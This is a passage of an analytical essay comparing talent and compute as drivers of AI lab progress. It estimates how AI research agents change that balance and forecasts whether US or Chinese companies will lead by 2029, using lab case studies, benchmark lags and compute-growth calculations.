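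Moonshot's compute is also known only roughly. Its researchers said on Reddit in November 2025 that they trained on H800s, a weaker Nvidia chip made for China, and had fewer chips than American labs. The company published enough about Kimi K2, released in July 2025, to estimate its pretraining compute. Pretraining with 32 billion active parameters on 15.5 trillion tokens took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations (own calculation). xAI released Grok 4 the same week, having used perhaps 170 times as much compute. Grok 4 was clearly the better model, but it had been trained in long reasoning and K2 had not yet.

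A year later the gap was much smaller. Interconnects reported in July 2026 that Moonshot's Kimi K3 ranked third on Artificial Analysis's index and cut the gap between American and Chinese models from 6–9 months to perhaps 3–5. It credits K3 to executing known methods well, such as scaling up data and training environments, whereas DeepSeek's R1 came from a quick change of direction. One example is Muon, a method for adjusting a model's weights during training. The American researcher Keller Jordan and others published it in 2024. Moonshot worked out how to use it in large training runs and reported that it needed about half the compute of the standard method.

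On December 3, 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was the best open model by Raschka's measure, with 337 points against 368 for Claude Fable 5.2. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 337 about 93 days earlier. This lag was 64 days when Moonshot published the weights in November, and it grows by a day each day until another open model scores higher. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

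The gap may be larger than three months. On the harder version of its index, Artificial Analysis had K3.1 Pro 12 points behind the leader, compared with three on the old version. K3.1 Pro did best of all models on one test of agents working in a computer terminal but scored only 37% on a set of very difficult academic questions, against 68% for Claude Opus 5.5. That pattern is typical of open models. *How far behind are open models?* found that they trail by more on private tests than on public ones. Moonshot is also one of the companies that Anthropic accuses of distilling Claude on a large scale, so some of the performance that seems to reflect Chinese talent may come from the American compute used to train Claude.

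### What seven labs can show

The table puts the cases side by side.

| Lab | Talent | Compute | Result by late 2026 | Main confounder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Hired stars from rivals in 2025 | Very large, and growing fast | Recovered from Llama 4; near the top on one index, outside the top six on another | Bought chips and people together |
| xAI | 11 co-founders, all gone by March 2026 | Very large, built in months | First in July 2025, outside the top six in October 2026 | Founders may have left because it was slipping |
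| Anthropic | Founders had led key work at OpenAI | Small at first, very large since | First on one index in November 2026 | Large investments came before it caught up |
| Safe Superintelligence | Sutskever and a very small team | About $3 billion raised by late 2025 | None that outsiders can see | Plans no early product |
| Thinking Machines | Former OpenAI leaders, several since departed | $2 billion raised in 2025 | Inkling, outside the top six | Under two years old |
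| DeepSeek | Strong team, mostly trained in China | Perhaps 50,000 chips in early 2025 | Four months behind with R1, further behind since | Distillation, and a rival's example to follow |
| Moonshot | A few hundred staff | Fewer and weaker chips than American labs | Best open model, about three months behind | Distillation |

No lab in the table reached first place with little compute. DeepSeek and Moonshot came within a few months of the leader, which is impressive but fits the earlier estimate that a lab with a tenth of the compute falls behind by months rather than years. Labs with plenty of compute but without the right people did badly, such as Meta with Llama 4 and Amazon, which placed behind Moonshot. However, Amazon rents many of its chips to customers, and its best open model may not be its best model. The pattern is consistent with an elasticity of substitution near 1, but it is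 too loose to distinguish 1 from 0.5 or 2.

The main obstacle to separating the effects of talent and compute is that labs tend to get both together. Investors gave Safe Superintelligence $3 billion because of who worked there, and Gross, Tulloch and Zoph then left small labs for companies with more chips. If investors fund top researchers and those researchers move to labs with more compute, the leading labs will have plenty of both, and seven histories aren't enough to separate the effects. Labs with much more of one than the other are more informative, but they are rare because they usually either acquire what they lack, as Anthropic did, or lose what they had.

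The sample also consists of labs people still talk about. Inflection AI raised $1.3 billion in June 2023 and was building a cluster of 22,000 H100s, but nine months later Microsoft hired two of its founders and most of its staff. A better sample would start with a group of talented researchers and follow all of them. The eight Google researchers who wrote the transformer paper in 2017 are a small example. Seven of them co-founded start-ups, including Cohere, Character.AI, Adept and Sakana AI, and none of these companies had a model among the six leaders in October 2026. Some weren't trying to, since one start-up designs medicines and another runs a blockchain. Two of the eight did their later work on frontier models at companies with large amounts of compute. Noam Shazeer left Character.AI in 2024 and returned to Google to help lead its Gemini models, and Łukasz Kaiser, the only one who didn't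 found a company, worked on reasoning models at OpenAI.

Finally, the results column depends on who does the measuring. *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* (Lee) reports that Epoch AI's index puts GPT-6 Astra two points above Claude Fable 5.1, while Artificial Analysis had it five points below. In November 2026, *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on 206 professional tasks in fields such as chip design and finance, while Artificial Analysis ranked Claude Fable 5.2 first. Gaps of a few points between OpenAI and Anthropic, or between Meta and either of them, are therefore too small to credit to any lab's researchers. The Chinese labs' lag is more robust because all these measures show it, but estimates of its length range from two to ten months.

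## Adjusting for AI systems that do research

Because AI models now do part of the research, it is becoming less accurate to compare labs as if they could have plenty of chips but too few researchers, or the reverse. A lab that runs thousands of copies of its own model to write code and plan experiments is using chips for work it once had to hire people to do.

### How compute buys labour

Some of a lab's research chips run experiments, and others run the AI agents that write code for those experiments and analyse the results. In the production function used earlier, the first group counts as compute and the second as labour. Labs don't publish the split, but Cunningham and colleagues cite OpenAI's statement in July 2026 that the share of its research compute spent on internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. Since a share can't exceed 100%, it was at most 1% at the start of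 that period, and it may still have been small at the end.

Using AI agents for research makes a shortage of chips more damaging, because a lab with fewer chips can also run fewer agents. In the earlier example, people did all the work, and a lab with the same human staff as its rival but a tenth of the compute had 32% of the rival's research effort (with an elasticity of substitution of 1 and equal weights). If agents do half of the rival's research labour, the lab with less compute can run only a tenth as many of them, and its research effort falls to 23% of the rival's. If agents do 90% of the labour, it falls to 14% (own calculations, assuming that agents and people do interchangeable work). The lab with less compute could rent agents from a rival, but only the ones the rival is willing to sell.

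### Testing AI systems for research taste

Agents that only write code leave research taste, the skill of choosing what is worth trying, to people. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tests whether models have part of that skill too, using eight open-ended tasks such as choosing training text for a small language model. The model under test acts as the researcher and describes each experiment in words. A second AI, always Claude Opus 4.8, writes the code, runs it on a single H100 chip and reports the results. Each attempt can use up to 40 hours of chip time.

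Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 human experts who had recently worked at places such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The experts worked under the same limits and with the same coding agent. At least two attempted each task, and the best attempt was the baseline. If the expert who made that attempt needed 40 hours of chip time to reach a score and a model needed 20, the model's compute multiplier is 2.

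Claude Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% range of 1.15 to 4.37. Its attempts cost an average of $282 each, compared with $9,123 for the experts, including their pay. If the result carried over to a frontier lab that had relied on experts like these, research effort would rise by 52% with equal weights, or by 74% if compute had a weight of two thirds (own calculations, assuming an elasticity of 1).

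The best models' multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before. Their final scores, measured against the experts' final scores, have doubled about every 15 months since 2023, with no sign of acceleration. Newer models reach a good result much sooner but don't finish correspondingly further ahead, probably because scores rise slowly late in an attempt, so a small advantage in score can correspond to many hours of chip time.

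Using the same coding agent throughout keeps programming skill out of the comparison, but it doesn't test whether a model can carry out its own ideas and notice when its own code has spoiled a result. Jaffe and Sherburn checked this by having Opus 4.8 both propose the ideas and write the code. Its multiplier was 0.80, compared with 0.84 when the work was divided. That is reassuring, but they checked only one model, and its partner in the divided version was another copy of itself.

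The tasks also leave out much of what makes frontier research hard. Each one fits on a single chip and comes with a clear score. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method on four tasks, the multiplier for Claude Opus 5.0 fell from 1.12 to 0.54. Four tasks are too few to measure the drop precisely. The experts might also have done worse without the scoring method, but they never attempted that version.

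None of the 540 model submissions that Jaffe and Sherburn classified contained a new idea. Most of the better ones combined published methods. But the human experts' submissions contained no new ideas either, so 40 hours on one chip may be too little to produce a new idea. TasteVal measures skill at refining known methods, which is different from inventing something like the transformer.

Elite researchers may also be better than the experts in the test, since the standard was the best of only about three people per task. In Epoch AI's example of the ten experiments, a superstar is 1.5 times as productive as a very good researcher. Someone that much better than TasteVal's experts would do worse than Opus 5.5 if the model's multiplier is 2.3, as estimated, but better if it is at the bottom of the estimated range.

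The tasks in TasteVal are also chosen in advance, while much of an elite researcher's value may lie in deciding which problems to work on. Anthropic built a separate test of that judgement, called TASTE, in which a model sees 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research and picks the one in each pair that it predicts experienced researchers preferred. Anthropic estimates that human researchers agree with the answers 77% of the time. Claude Fable 5, the best model it tested, matched them 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Models seem further behind people at choosing problems than at designing experiments, though the researchers' preferences may not be right.

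### Whether AI is speeding up the labs

If AI were already replacing researchers on a large scale, labs should be progressing faster. In October 2026 Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up, and its internal index of model capability had been rising at a steady rate, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026).

Huxiu's *AI 开始“自我改进”，我们真的完了……吗？* (2026), an article on a Chinese news site, reports that AI completed 91.3% of DeepMind's code changes as of September. But only 11.9% of the requests to merge code were fully autonomous, meaning that a person gave fewer than three rounds of instructions. In the rest, people had to set the direction, correct the AI repeatedly or rewrite important parts.

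Huxiu uses Amdahl's law, a rule from computing, to explain why writing code faster doesn't speed up progress by the same amount. Speeding up one part of a process helps only in proportion to the time that part takes. If writing code took a third of the time needed to improve a model and AI made it instant, the whole process would be only 1.5 times as fast (my example). Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that its engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did between 2021 and 2025, but this does not necessarily mean that they improve models eight times as fast.

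DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, sounded more enthusiastic a few weeks later. In an interview published on November 29, he called recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors, a major factor in the lab's recent gains (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026). The lab had released four Gemini 4 models in five weeks. According to Faisal's *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (2026), Kavukcuoglu did not claim that the process runs on its own.

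His statement and the October report could both be true. If improvements are getting harder to find, a lab might need a lot of help from AI just to keep its old pace. But they differ on Gemini 4 Argon, the first of the four models, which scored above the trend. The October report attributed that score to extra compute and organisational investment. The report deserves more weight than the interview because it drew on measurements over time, although neither can show how fast DeepMind would have moved without AI.

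Public records suggest the same conclusion as the October report. *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026), from the AI evaluation group METR, looked for changes in the pace of discovery in several fields and found them in mathematics and software vulnerabilities. It found no comparable change in the records for training a small language model or an image classifier as efficiently as possible, even though AI had contributed to both. METR called this something of a puzzle, because AI had been setting new records on individual optimisation problems since January.

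Epoch AI's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026) tested six recent models on tasks from the organisation's own work and graded the results by hand. No model met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees on any task, although two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, even though the two score about the same on Epoch AI's general index.

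On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the main findings. They also preferred their own output to better human work, a serious weakness in a system meant to decide which results a lab should build on. Similarly, TasteVal found that the strongest experts first measured how much scores varied by chance and ignored any improvement smaller than that, while Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check whether an improvement was real.

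Epoch AI studies AI but doesn't build frontier models, so its tasks are only a rough guide to work inside a lab. Another of its tests, InnovationEval, is more relevant to whether AI can automate AI research. Owen (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, concludes from early results that it can't yet. That could change quickly. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, add that these abilities are also getting harder to measure.

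### Whether the process could sustain itself

Better AI speeds up research, which produces better AI. Cunningham and colleagues calculated how strong this feedback would have to be for progress to keep accelerating without more staff or chips. They measured capability on Epoch AI's index, where successive releases may differ by about a point.

They first assume that algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both been growing about threefold a year, so that in the long run 1% more effort brings 1% more efficiency. Judging by past models, multiplying effective compute by 2.7 adds about 6.5 points to the index. For the process to sustain itself, those 6.5 points must multiply research effort by at least 2.7, which is about 15% more effort for each point.

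They estimate the actual figure at about 9% per point. In a survey, Anthropic's staff reported that Claude made them four times as productive. By then, Anthropic's models had gained about 16 points since the first coding agents appeared. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. METR's survey of technical workers found gains of 1.4 to 2 times, which would give only 2% to 4% per point. Reaching the threshold over those 16 points would have required an almost twelvefold gain (own calculations).

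However, the 15% threshold depends on how fast efficiency grows, and estimates of that growth vary widely. If efficiency grew sixfold a year, the threshold would be about 9%, the same as the estimate for current models. If it grew tenfold, the threshold would be about 7% (own calculations, keeping the growth of research effort at threefold). Cunningham and colleagues also expect each percentage point to have a larger effect as models improve.

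TasteVal adds a second way for AI to speed up research, by getting more out of each experiment. Jaffe and Sherburn calculate that this would make progress self-sustaining under most of the plausible assumptions if AI directed every experiment and labs spent nothing on human researchers. If a third of research spending still went to people, progress would not be self-sustaining once experiments took more than about 30% of spending, and labs appear to spend much more than that.

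Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) objects to models in which enough weak researchers can always replace a strong one. In the standard model, for example, some number of first-year computer science students would do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli instead divides research into tasks and separates two kinds of progress. Capability is the share of tasks that AI can do at all, and efficiency is how much work it does per unit of compute on those tasks.

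AI capability and efficiency both have to improve fast enough. If AI only gets more efficient, the tasks that still need people limit overall progress. If it only learns to do more tasks, the lab has to spread the same chips over all of them and gains no extra AI workers. Tadepalli compares the speed of each kind of progress with the growth in research staff to get a ratio, which must exceed 1 for both. His central estimates are 3.45 for capability and 1.07 for efficiency, so efficiency is barely above the threshold.

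When he varied his assumptions across the published evidence, both ratios exceeded 1 in 49% of simulations, though he warns against reading that figure as a probability. Knowing the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the result. His model covers only the compute that runs AI researchers and assumes that a shortage of compute for experiments never slows research, so it probably overstates how easy acceleration is.

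### Two predictions for elite researchers

Epoch AI expects elite researchers to become more valuable. As research turns into managing large numbers of AI agents, people with deep intuition and years of experience running teams should become more productive, and their pay should rise. The opposite prediction is that AI will match their taste, and a lab can then run another copy of a model instead of bidding for a researcher.

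Tadepalli's model suggests that both could happen, one after the other. The table shows a lab whose agents can do 100 times as much work as its human staff. Each figure is a multiple of its value without AI (own calculations, using his central value of 0.61 for the elasticity of substitution between tasks).

| Share of research tasks AI can do | The lab's total research effort | What one more researcher adds |
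|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 |
| 50% | 5 | 5 |
| 90% | 68 | 23 |
| 99% | 101 | 1 |

At 90% automation, people do the few tasks that all the agents' work depends on, so each person is worth far more than before. At 99%, agents can do nearly all of those tasks too, and an extra researcher is one more worker among many. All researchers are equal in the model, but the last tasks to be automated may well be the ones elite researchers do best, such as choosing problems. The value of elite researchers would then peak later than that of others.

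Scarce compute limits the gains in the meantime. An elite researcher with 1,000 agents can prepare many more experiments, but if the lab can still run only ten large ones at a time, it needs only a few people to choose them. Those few could become extremely valuable, while other excellent researchers gain little.

The two predictions differ in what they imply for pay, hiring and output.

| | If elite researchers gain | If AI matches their taste | Seen by December 2026 |
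|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | Top pay rises faster than average pay, especially for experienced managers | Offers to stars fall towards ordinary pay | Enormous offers in 2025, no good data on top pay since |
| Hiring | Labs compete for a few people and give each of them more chips | Labs buy chips instead of hiring, and research staff stops growing | Anthropic's total staff still growing fast |
| Output | Labs with the best people pull ahead of others with similar chips and models | Labs with similar chips and models get similar results, whoever works there | No clear pattern |

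Anthropic's growing headcount suggests that AI isn't yet replacing people overall, but it includes sales and other staff, so it is weak evidence about elite researchers. High pay is also weak evidence that labs expect to keep needing these researchers. A lab that expected AI to match its best people within two years might still pay them a fortune now if it thought those two years would determine which lab won the race.

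Tests that compare people's research decisions with a model's are more useful. Cunningham and colleagues cite one from Anthropic, in which Claude Mythos Preview made better decisions than human researchers 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for the Claude models of 2025. The researchers still did at least as well in about a third of cases. Whether elite researchers keep their value depends partly on how many of those cases involve large, expensive experiments, where bad choices waste the most money.

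## Forecasting whether the United States or China leads

A company can hire a rival's staff within weeks, but a country's stock of researchers and chips changes slowly. This section forecasts which country's companies will have the most capable released model at the end of 2029. The United States would be further ahead if leading also meant having more frontier companies, running more experiments or serving more users, because a country with few chips can still concentrate them on one model.

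### Where the researchers work

The most detailed count of researchers comes from Carnegie China, a research centre of the Carnegie Endowment. For *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?*, published in September 2026, Damien Ma and Binyi Yang studied researchers with papers at NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine-learning conference that accepted 5,823 papers by 25,677 authors. They traced the careers of more than 10,000 of these authors and found that 41% worked in China and 34% in the United States. In 2022 the shares were 27% and 46% respectively.

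China's lead is larger among people starting out. Of the researchers traced, 57% took their first degree in China and 13% in the United States. Many then move to the United States, which had a net gain of 2,145 researchers, while China had a net loss of 1,729. But more of those who train in China now stay there.

The new figures may not be fully comparable with the old ones, because the 2022 edition used a small random sample while the 2025 edition covers 40% of all authors. The data came from career histories that researchers enter themselves on OpenReview, the site that handles the conference's submissions, according to Stan (2026), *China overtakes the US in elite AI talent, Carnegie China finds*. If Chinese and American authors differ in how fully they fill in their profiles, the shares will be somewhat off. However, a separate count by The Economist also found a growing Chinese share,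 with 51% of the 2025 authors having started out in China, up from 29% in 2019, according to 凤凰网's *美媒：全球近六成顶尖AI人才本科出自中国，41%最终留在中国工作* (2026), a Chinese summary of an article by Ma in the Washington Post.

China's lead in AI researchers shrinks as the definition of talent narrows. The same summary gives figures from Digital Science, a research data company, of 51,000 active AI researchers in China and 14,000 in the United States, a ratio of 3.6 to one. Among the NeurIPS authors, the ratio is 1.2 to one (own calculations). Nobody has published a count of the people who can run a frontier training project, but most of the companies that run such projects are American.

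### What conference counts miss

Frontier labs publish little of their best work, so many of their researchers never appear in a conference sample. Google employed more authors in the 2022 sample than any other institution, but Peking University and Tsinghua University ranked first and second in 2025. This probably happened because universities submitted many more papers and the labs published less of their work. A large decline in the quality of Google's researchers is unlikely, because the company released some of the world's best models during those three years.

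Counts of NeurIPS authors also include people who don't work in labs that train frontier models. The conference covers a broad range of technical work, including ways to compress models or adapt them to new uses. A professor who writes about compression counts as much as someone who decides what goes into a training run, who is left out if they haven't published there.

The American part of the conference sample is a poor guide to who works at any particular American lab, because staff makeup varies widely between labs. KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics* cites a finding that 38% of top researchers at US organisations in 2022 had graduated from Chinese universities. Carnegie China found that this share had risen by four points by 2025, which makes it about 42% (own calculation). But only 15% of the people credited on OpenAI's GPT-5 had a degree from a Chinese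 university, according to the Economist analysis that 凤凰网 cites. On a leaked list of Meta's first superintelligence team, half the members came from China.

The counts are better evidence about the pool labs will hire from over the next few years. DeepSeek recruited most of its researchers from Chinese institutions, and that pool is growing.

### Who has the compute

Compute gives the opposite ranking. Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that the United States had acquired 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022, and 78% of the compute added in the first half of 2026, as yam News' *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成* (2026) reports. China had about 18% of the chips but only 10% of the computing performance, because it relies on weaker chips. The average chip in China therefore performs about half as well as the average chip elsewhere, and the United States has roughly seven times as much AI compute as China (own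 calculations).

These estimates leave out smuggling. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* counts as Chinese the chips it infers were sold to companies based in China, such as the Nvidia models designed to comply with US export rules. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* describes trade data consistent with more than $3 billion of chips smuggled through Malaysia. At an assumed price of $35,000 each, that would be around 86,000 chips (own calculation), which would be very useful to a single lab but would barely change the national ratio. Chinese companies can also rent chips in other countries.

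Chinese officials and state media cite a smaller gap in computing capacity. *China's share of global computing capacity likely to reach 30% by 2030* (Li, 2026) reports an estimate by Wu Hequan of the Chinese Academy of Engineering that China has 21% of the global total and the United States 46%. Wu's figures appear to include ordinary computing, which is of little use for training frontier models.

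The gap is likely to widen if China has to rely on its own chips. Huawei, its biggest AI chip developer, has passed Nvidia as the country's main source of AI compute, at least on paper, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*. Yet Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. Epoch AI thinks this share could fall to around 1% by 2028 if Huawei can't get foreign memory chips, which AI chips need in large quantities.

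Individual data centres show a similar gap. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, used satellite images to study one of China's largest AI data centres, in Inner Mongolia. They estimate that it has about 7% of the compute of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest, and expect it to remain far behind until at least 2028.

American compute is also concentrated in a few companies. Epoch AI calculates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. They average 14% each, which is more than all Chinese companies own together (own calculation). Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle rent much of their compute to other companies, including the frontier labs.

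The amount a lab puts into one model matters more for this forecast than the national total. The table uses estimates that Epoch AI publishes with its capability index.

| Model | Released | Training compute (operations) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 (xAI) | July 2025 | 5 × 10²⁶, speculative | 147.4 |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10²⁵, speculative | 150.0 |
| Qwen3-Max (Alibaba) | September 2025 | 1.5 × 10²⁵, speculative | 144.9 |
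| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | 4.2 × 10²⁴ | 146.5 |
| Kimi K2.5 (Moonshot) | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | 148.2 |

GPT-5 used about 11 times as much compute as Kimi K2.5 and 16 times as much as DeepSeek-V3.2, but only about four times as much as Alibaba's Qwen3-Max (own calculations). Ten times is therefore a fair round number for the compute gap between OpenAI and leading Chinese labs other than Alibaba.

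### What is known about data

Nobody publishes a national total for training data, and it isn't clear what one would include. Labs in both countries can use the public web, and a shortage of text doesn't seem to be holding back the Chinese companies that make most of the leading open models. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes a finding from August 2025 that recent open models were trained on 20 times more data per parameter than DeepMind's 2022 scaling laws recommend.

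China may have an advantage in data from the physical world. *Two Loops* (2026), a paper for the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises the US Congress, argues that cheap open models are spreading through Chinese factories, logistics networks and robots, which then generate real-world data. That data should help with robotics, but it would do less for the software, science and office work on which labs compete now.

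American labs have more data on how people use chatbots and coding assistants. Also, when a company publishes its model's weights, many users run the model on their own machines, where the company can't see how they use it. User data would become more valuable if closed labs began training directly on it. Neither advantage has been quantified, so the rest of this forecast accounts for data only through distillation, which gives Chinese labs some of the benefit of American labs' spending.

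### Turning a compute gap into months

A lab with a tenth of the leader's effective compute is roughly where the leader was when it had a tenth of what it has now. The lag is therefore the time the leader took to grow tenfold:

lag in years = ln(gap) / ln(annual growth in effective compute)

If training compute grows 4.5-fold a year and algorithmic efficiency threefold, effective compute grows 13.5-fold. The threefold figure is at the low end of the estimates, but it matches the progress that seems to have reached most developers. At 13.5-fold annual growth, a tenfold gap in effective compute corresponds to a lag of ln 10 / ln 13.5 ≈ 0.88 years, or 10.6 months.

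Copying through distillation shortens the lag. Epoch AI guessed that distillation reduces the compute a lab needs severalfold, but probably not tenfold. If the reduction is threefold, the gap in effective compute falls from 10-fold to 3.3-fold, and the lag falls to about five and a half months.

Compute may be growing more slowly than 4.5-fold a year. Emberson finds in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that the world's total AI compute has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. Josh You finds in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that the amount of compute sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. The table repeats the calculation at those rates (own calculations).

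| Growth in training compute | Growth in efficiency | Lag with a tenfold gap | Lag if copying recovers a factor of three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.5-fold | Sixfold | 8.4 months | 4.4 months |
| 4.5-fold | Threefold | 10.6 months | 5.6 months |
| 3.3-fold | Threefold | 12.0 months | 6.3 months |
| 2.5-fold | Threefold | 13.7 months | 7.2 months |
| None | Threefold | 25.2 months | 13.2 months |

If compute grows more slowly for everyone, the trailing lab takes longer to reach the leader's current level, even if the ratio between their compute stays the same. A slowdown in chip production would therefore leave Chinese labs further behind in time, unless it hit American labs harder.

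The lag depends only weakly on the size of the gap. At 13.5-fold growth a year, each doubling of the gap adds about 3.2 months to the lag (own calculation). With the national gap of about sevenfold instead of the tenfold gap, the lag is nine months without copying and four months with it.

### What better researchers would be worth

Suppose that a Chinese lab has better researchers than its American rival and improves its algorithmic efficiency fourfold a year while the rival manages threefold. Its effective compute would rise by a third each year relative to the rival's, so it would need about eight years to close a tenfold compute gap. Its lag would shrink by about 1.3 months a year. If copying had already closed a factor of three of the gap, the lab would still need a little over four years (own calculations).

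That is an optimistic case, because improving fourfold instead of threefold requires about 26% more research effort. If the elasticity of research effort to staff is one third, a lab with the same chips as its rival would need about twice as many researchers of the same quality to achieve that. With a tenth of the chips, it would need about 200 times as many (own calculations, assuming that efficiency gains grow in proportion to research effort and that the elasticity of substitution is 1).

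China's lead among the NeurIPS authors, 41% to 34%, is small by comparison. Even if every author worked on frontier models, China would have about 19% more researchers, which would add about 6% to research effort. At that rate, with equal chips for research, China would need about 36 years to make up for a tenfold shortage of training compute (own calculation).

These calculations measure talent as a number of average researchers, so they undervalue a lab that chooses much better experiments. If its choices made each experiment twice as informative, its research effort would rise by about 59% with compute weighted at two thirds (own calculation). But American labs could also hire researchers who choose experiments this well, and they usually pay more than Chinese labs.

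### What a breakthrough would change

The calculations above leave out the possibility that a new method will make their estimates obsolete. The transformer was such a method, and so was training models to reason at length. A Chinese lab that found an idea worth a tenfold gain in efficiency would match an American lab that had ten times its compute.

A Chinese lab that drew level with the American labs through a new method would probably stay level for months rather than years. Several labs built reasoning models within four months of OpenAI previewing its own, and the leading Chinese labs make copying easier by publishing their weights and describing many of their methods. Once the American labs had the method, they could apply it with ten times as many chips. To keep its advantage, the Chinese lab would have to hide the method or find one that gained little from extra compute.

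Richer labs are also more likely to make discoveries, since they can run more experiments. But a shortage of compute can push researchers towards ideas that richer labs don't bother with. *Faced with less compute and fewer tokens* (Osmonbekov, 2026) quotes the semiconductor analyst Brendan Burke as saying that Chinese labs cut the computation for attention, the part of a model that relates words to one another, by about a factor of ten. He thinks they looked for this saving because they had less compute. A lab can't count on finding more savings like this, and American labs can adopt any that are published.

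The chance of such a discovery, which the calculation cannot quantify, is the best reason not to be certain that the United States will lead.

### How far behind Chinese models were in late 2026

Most measurements of China's lag behind the United States compare open models with closed ones. This is a reasonable stand-in because Chinese companies make most of the leading open models, and their closed models don't seem to be further ahead than their open ones. In April 2026, Alibaba's closed Qwen 3.6 Max scored 150.2 on Epoch AI's index, slightly below the 151.6 scored by Moonshot's open Kimi K2.6.

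| Source | What it measured | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, November 2026 | One general index, when Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights came out | 2 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | The same model a month later | 3 months |
| Epoch AI, since January 2026 | Its general index | 4 months |
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Reasoning about furniture assembly | 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking skills | 6–7 months |
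| *How far behind are open models?* | Public tests | 4–6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Private tests | 8–10 months |

Government testers have found similar lags. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) put the lag on hacking at four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025, according to its *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026). AISI then found that Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights came out in November, performed about as well on three new tests as Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, which came out in June, a lag of about five months (own calculation).

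A model that is only a few months behind can be much less capable. American and British testers had assessed Moonshot's previous model, Kimi K3, in July. According to NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), one of the tests measures whether a model can turn a known software weakness into a working attack. *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reports that K3 scored 32.2% overall, against an average of 76.2% for the top American models. K3 was only a few months behind, but the gap was this large because American models had improved so fast at hacking that spring.

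Press reports often give the gap as a percentage of a test score, which makes it look smaller. Bloomberg Intelligence put it at a record low of 6% in June 2026, down from an average of 10% to 15% over the previous year, according to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), from the state newspaper China Daily, put it at around 3% in October. Converting either figure into months requires knowing how fast the leading score rises. A 6% gap is three months if that score rises by 2% a month, and six months if it rises by 1% (own example).

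Percentages also depend on how hard the test is. Kimi K3.1 Pro's gap was three points on Artificial Analysis's old index and about 12 points on the harder one.

The calculated lag of 5.5 months falls in the middle of the measured lags. Without copying, the calculated lag is 10.6 months, longer than any measured lag, so something must be helping the followers. Distillation is the obvious candidate, but the leaders' training runs may also be less than ten times as large as the followers'.

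Kimi K2.5 can be used to check the formula more directly, because Epoch AI has estimated both its compute and its score. GPT-5 used an estimated 11 times as much compute as K2.5, for which the formula gives a lag of 11 months without copying and six months with it. GPT-5 came out almost six months before K2.5 and scored higher, so the true lag was at least that long (own calculations). However, both scores have wide error ranges, and the estimate of GPT-5's compute is speculative.

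American companies may also lead by more than the gap between released models. Raschka points out that labs may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. If American labs typically wait three months before releasing a model and Chinese labs release theirs immediately, the true lag is three months longer than the measured one.

### Three scenarios for the end of 2029

In the first two scenarios, people still direct most of the research at leading labs. In one, chips stay scarce in China, meaning its best-equipped lab has less than a third of the compute of its American rivals. In the other, that lab has a third or more. In the third scenario, AI systems choose, run and judge most experiments, regardless of China's chip supply.

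The probabilities are judgements made here and not taken from a source. The lags come from the formula, adjusted as explained below.

| Scenario | Probability | Chance that an American company has the best released model | Likely Chinese lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips stay scarce in China | 45% | 90% | 6 to 11 months |
| Chips catch up | 10% | 60% | Up to 4 months |
| AI does most research | 45% | 90% | 6 months to well over a year |

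The probability-weighted average gives the United States about an 87% chance of having the best released model (own calculation). China has most of the remaining probability.

If people still direct research, the most likely outcome is that chips stay scarce in China, because Huawei's output is far below Nvidia's and the supply of memory limits how fast it can grow. In April 2026, Epoch AI expected the gap between Chinese and American AI to narrow little within two or three years, and quoted Tang Jie of Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) as suggesting that the gap might already be widening.

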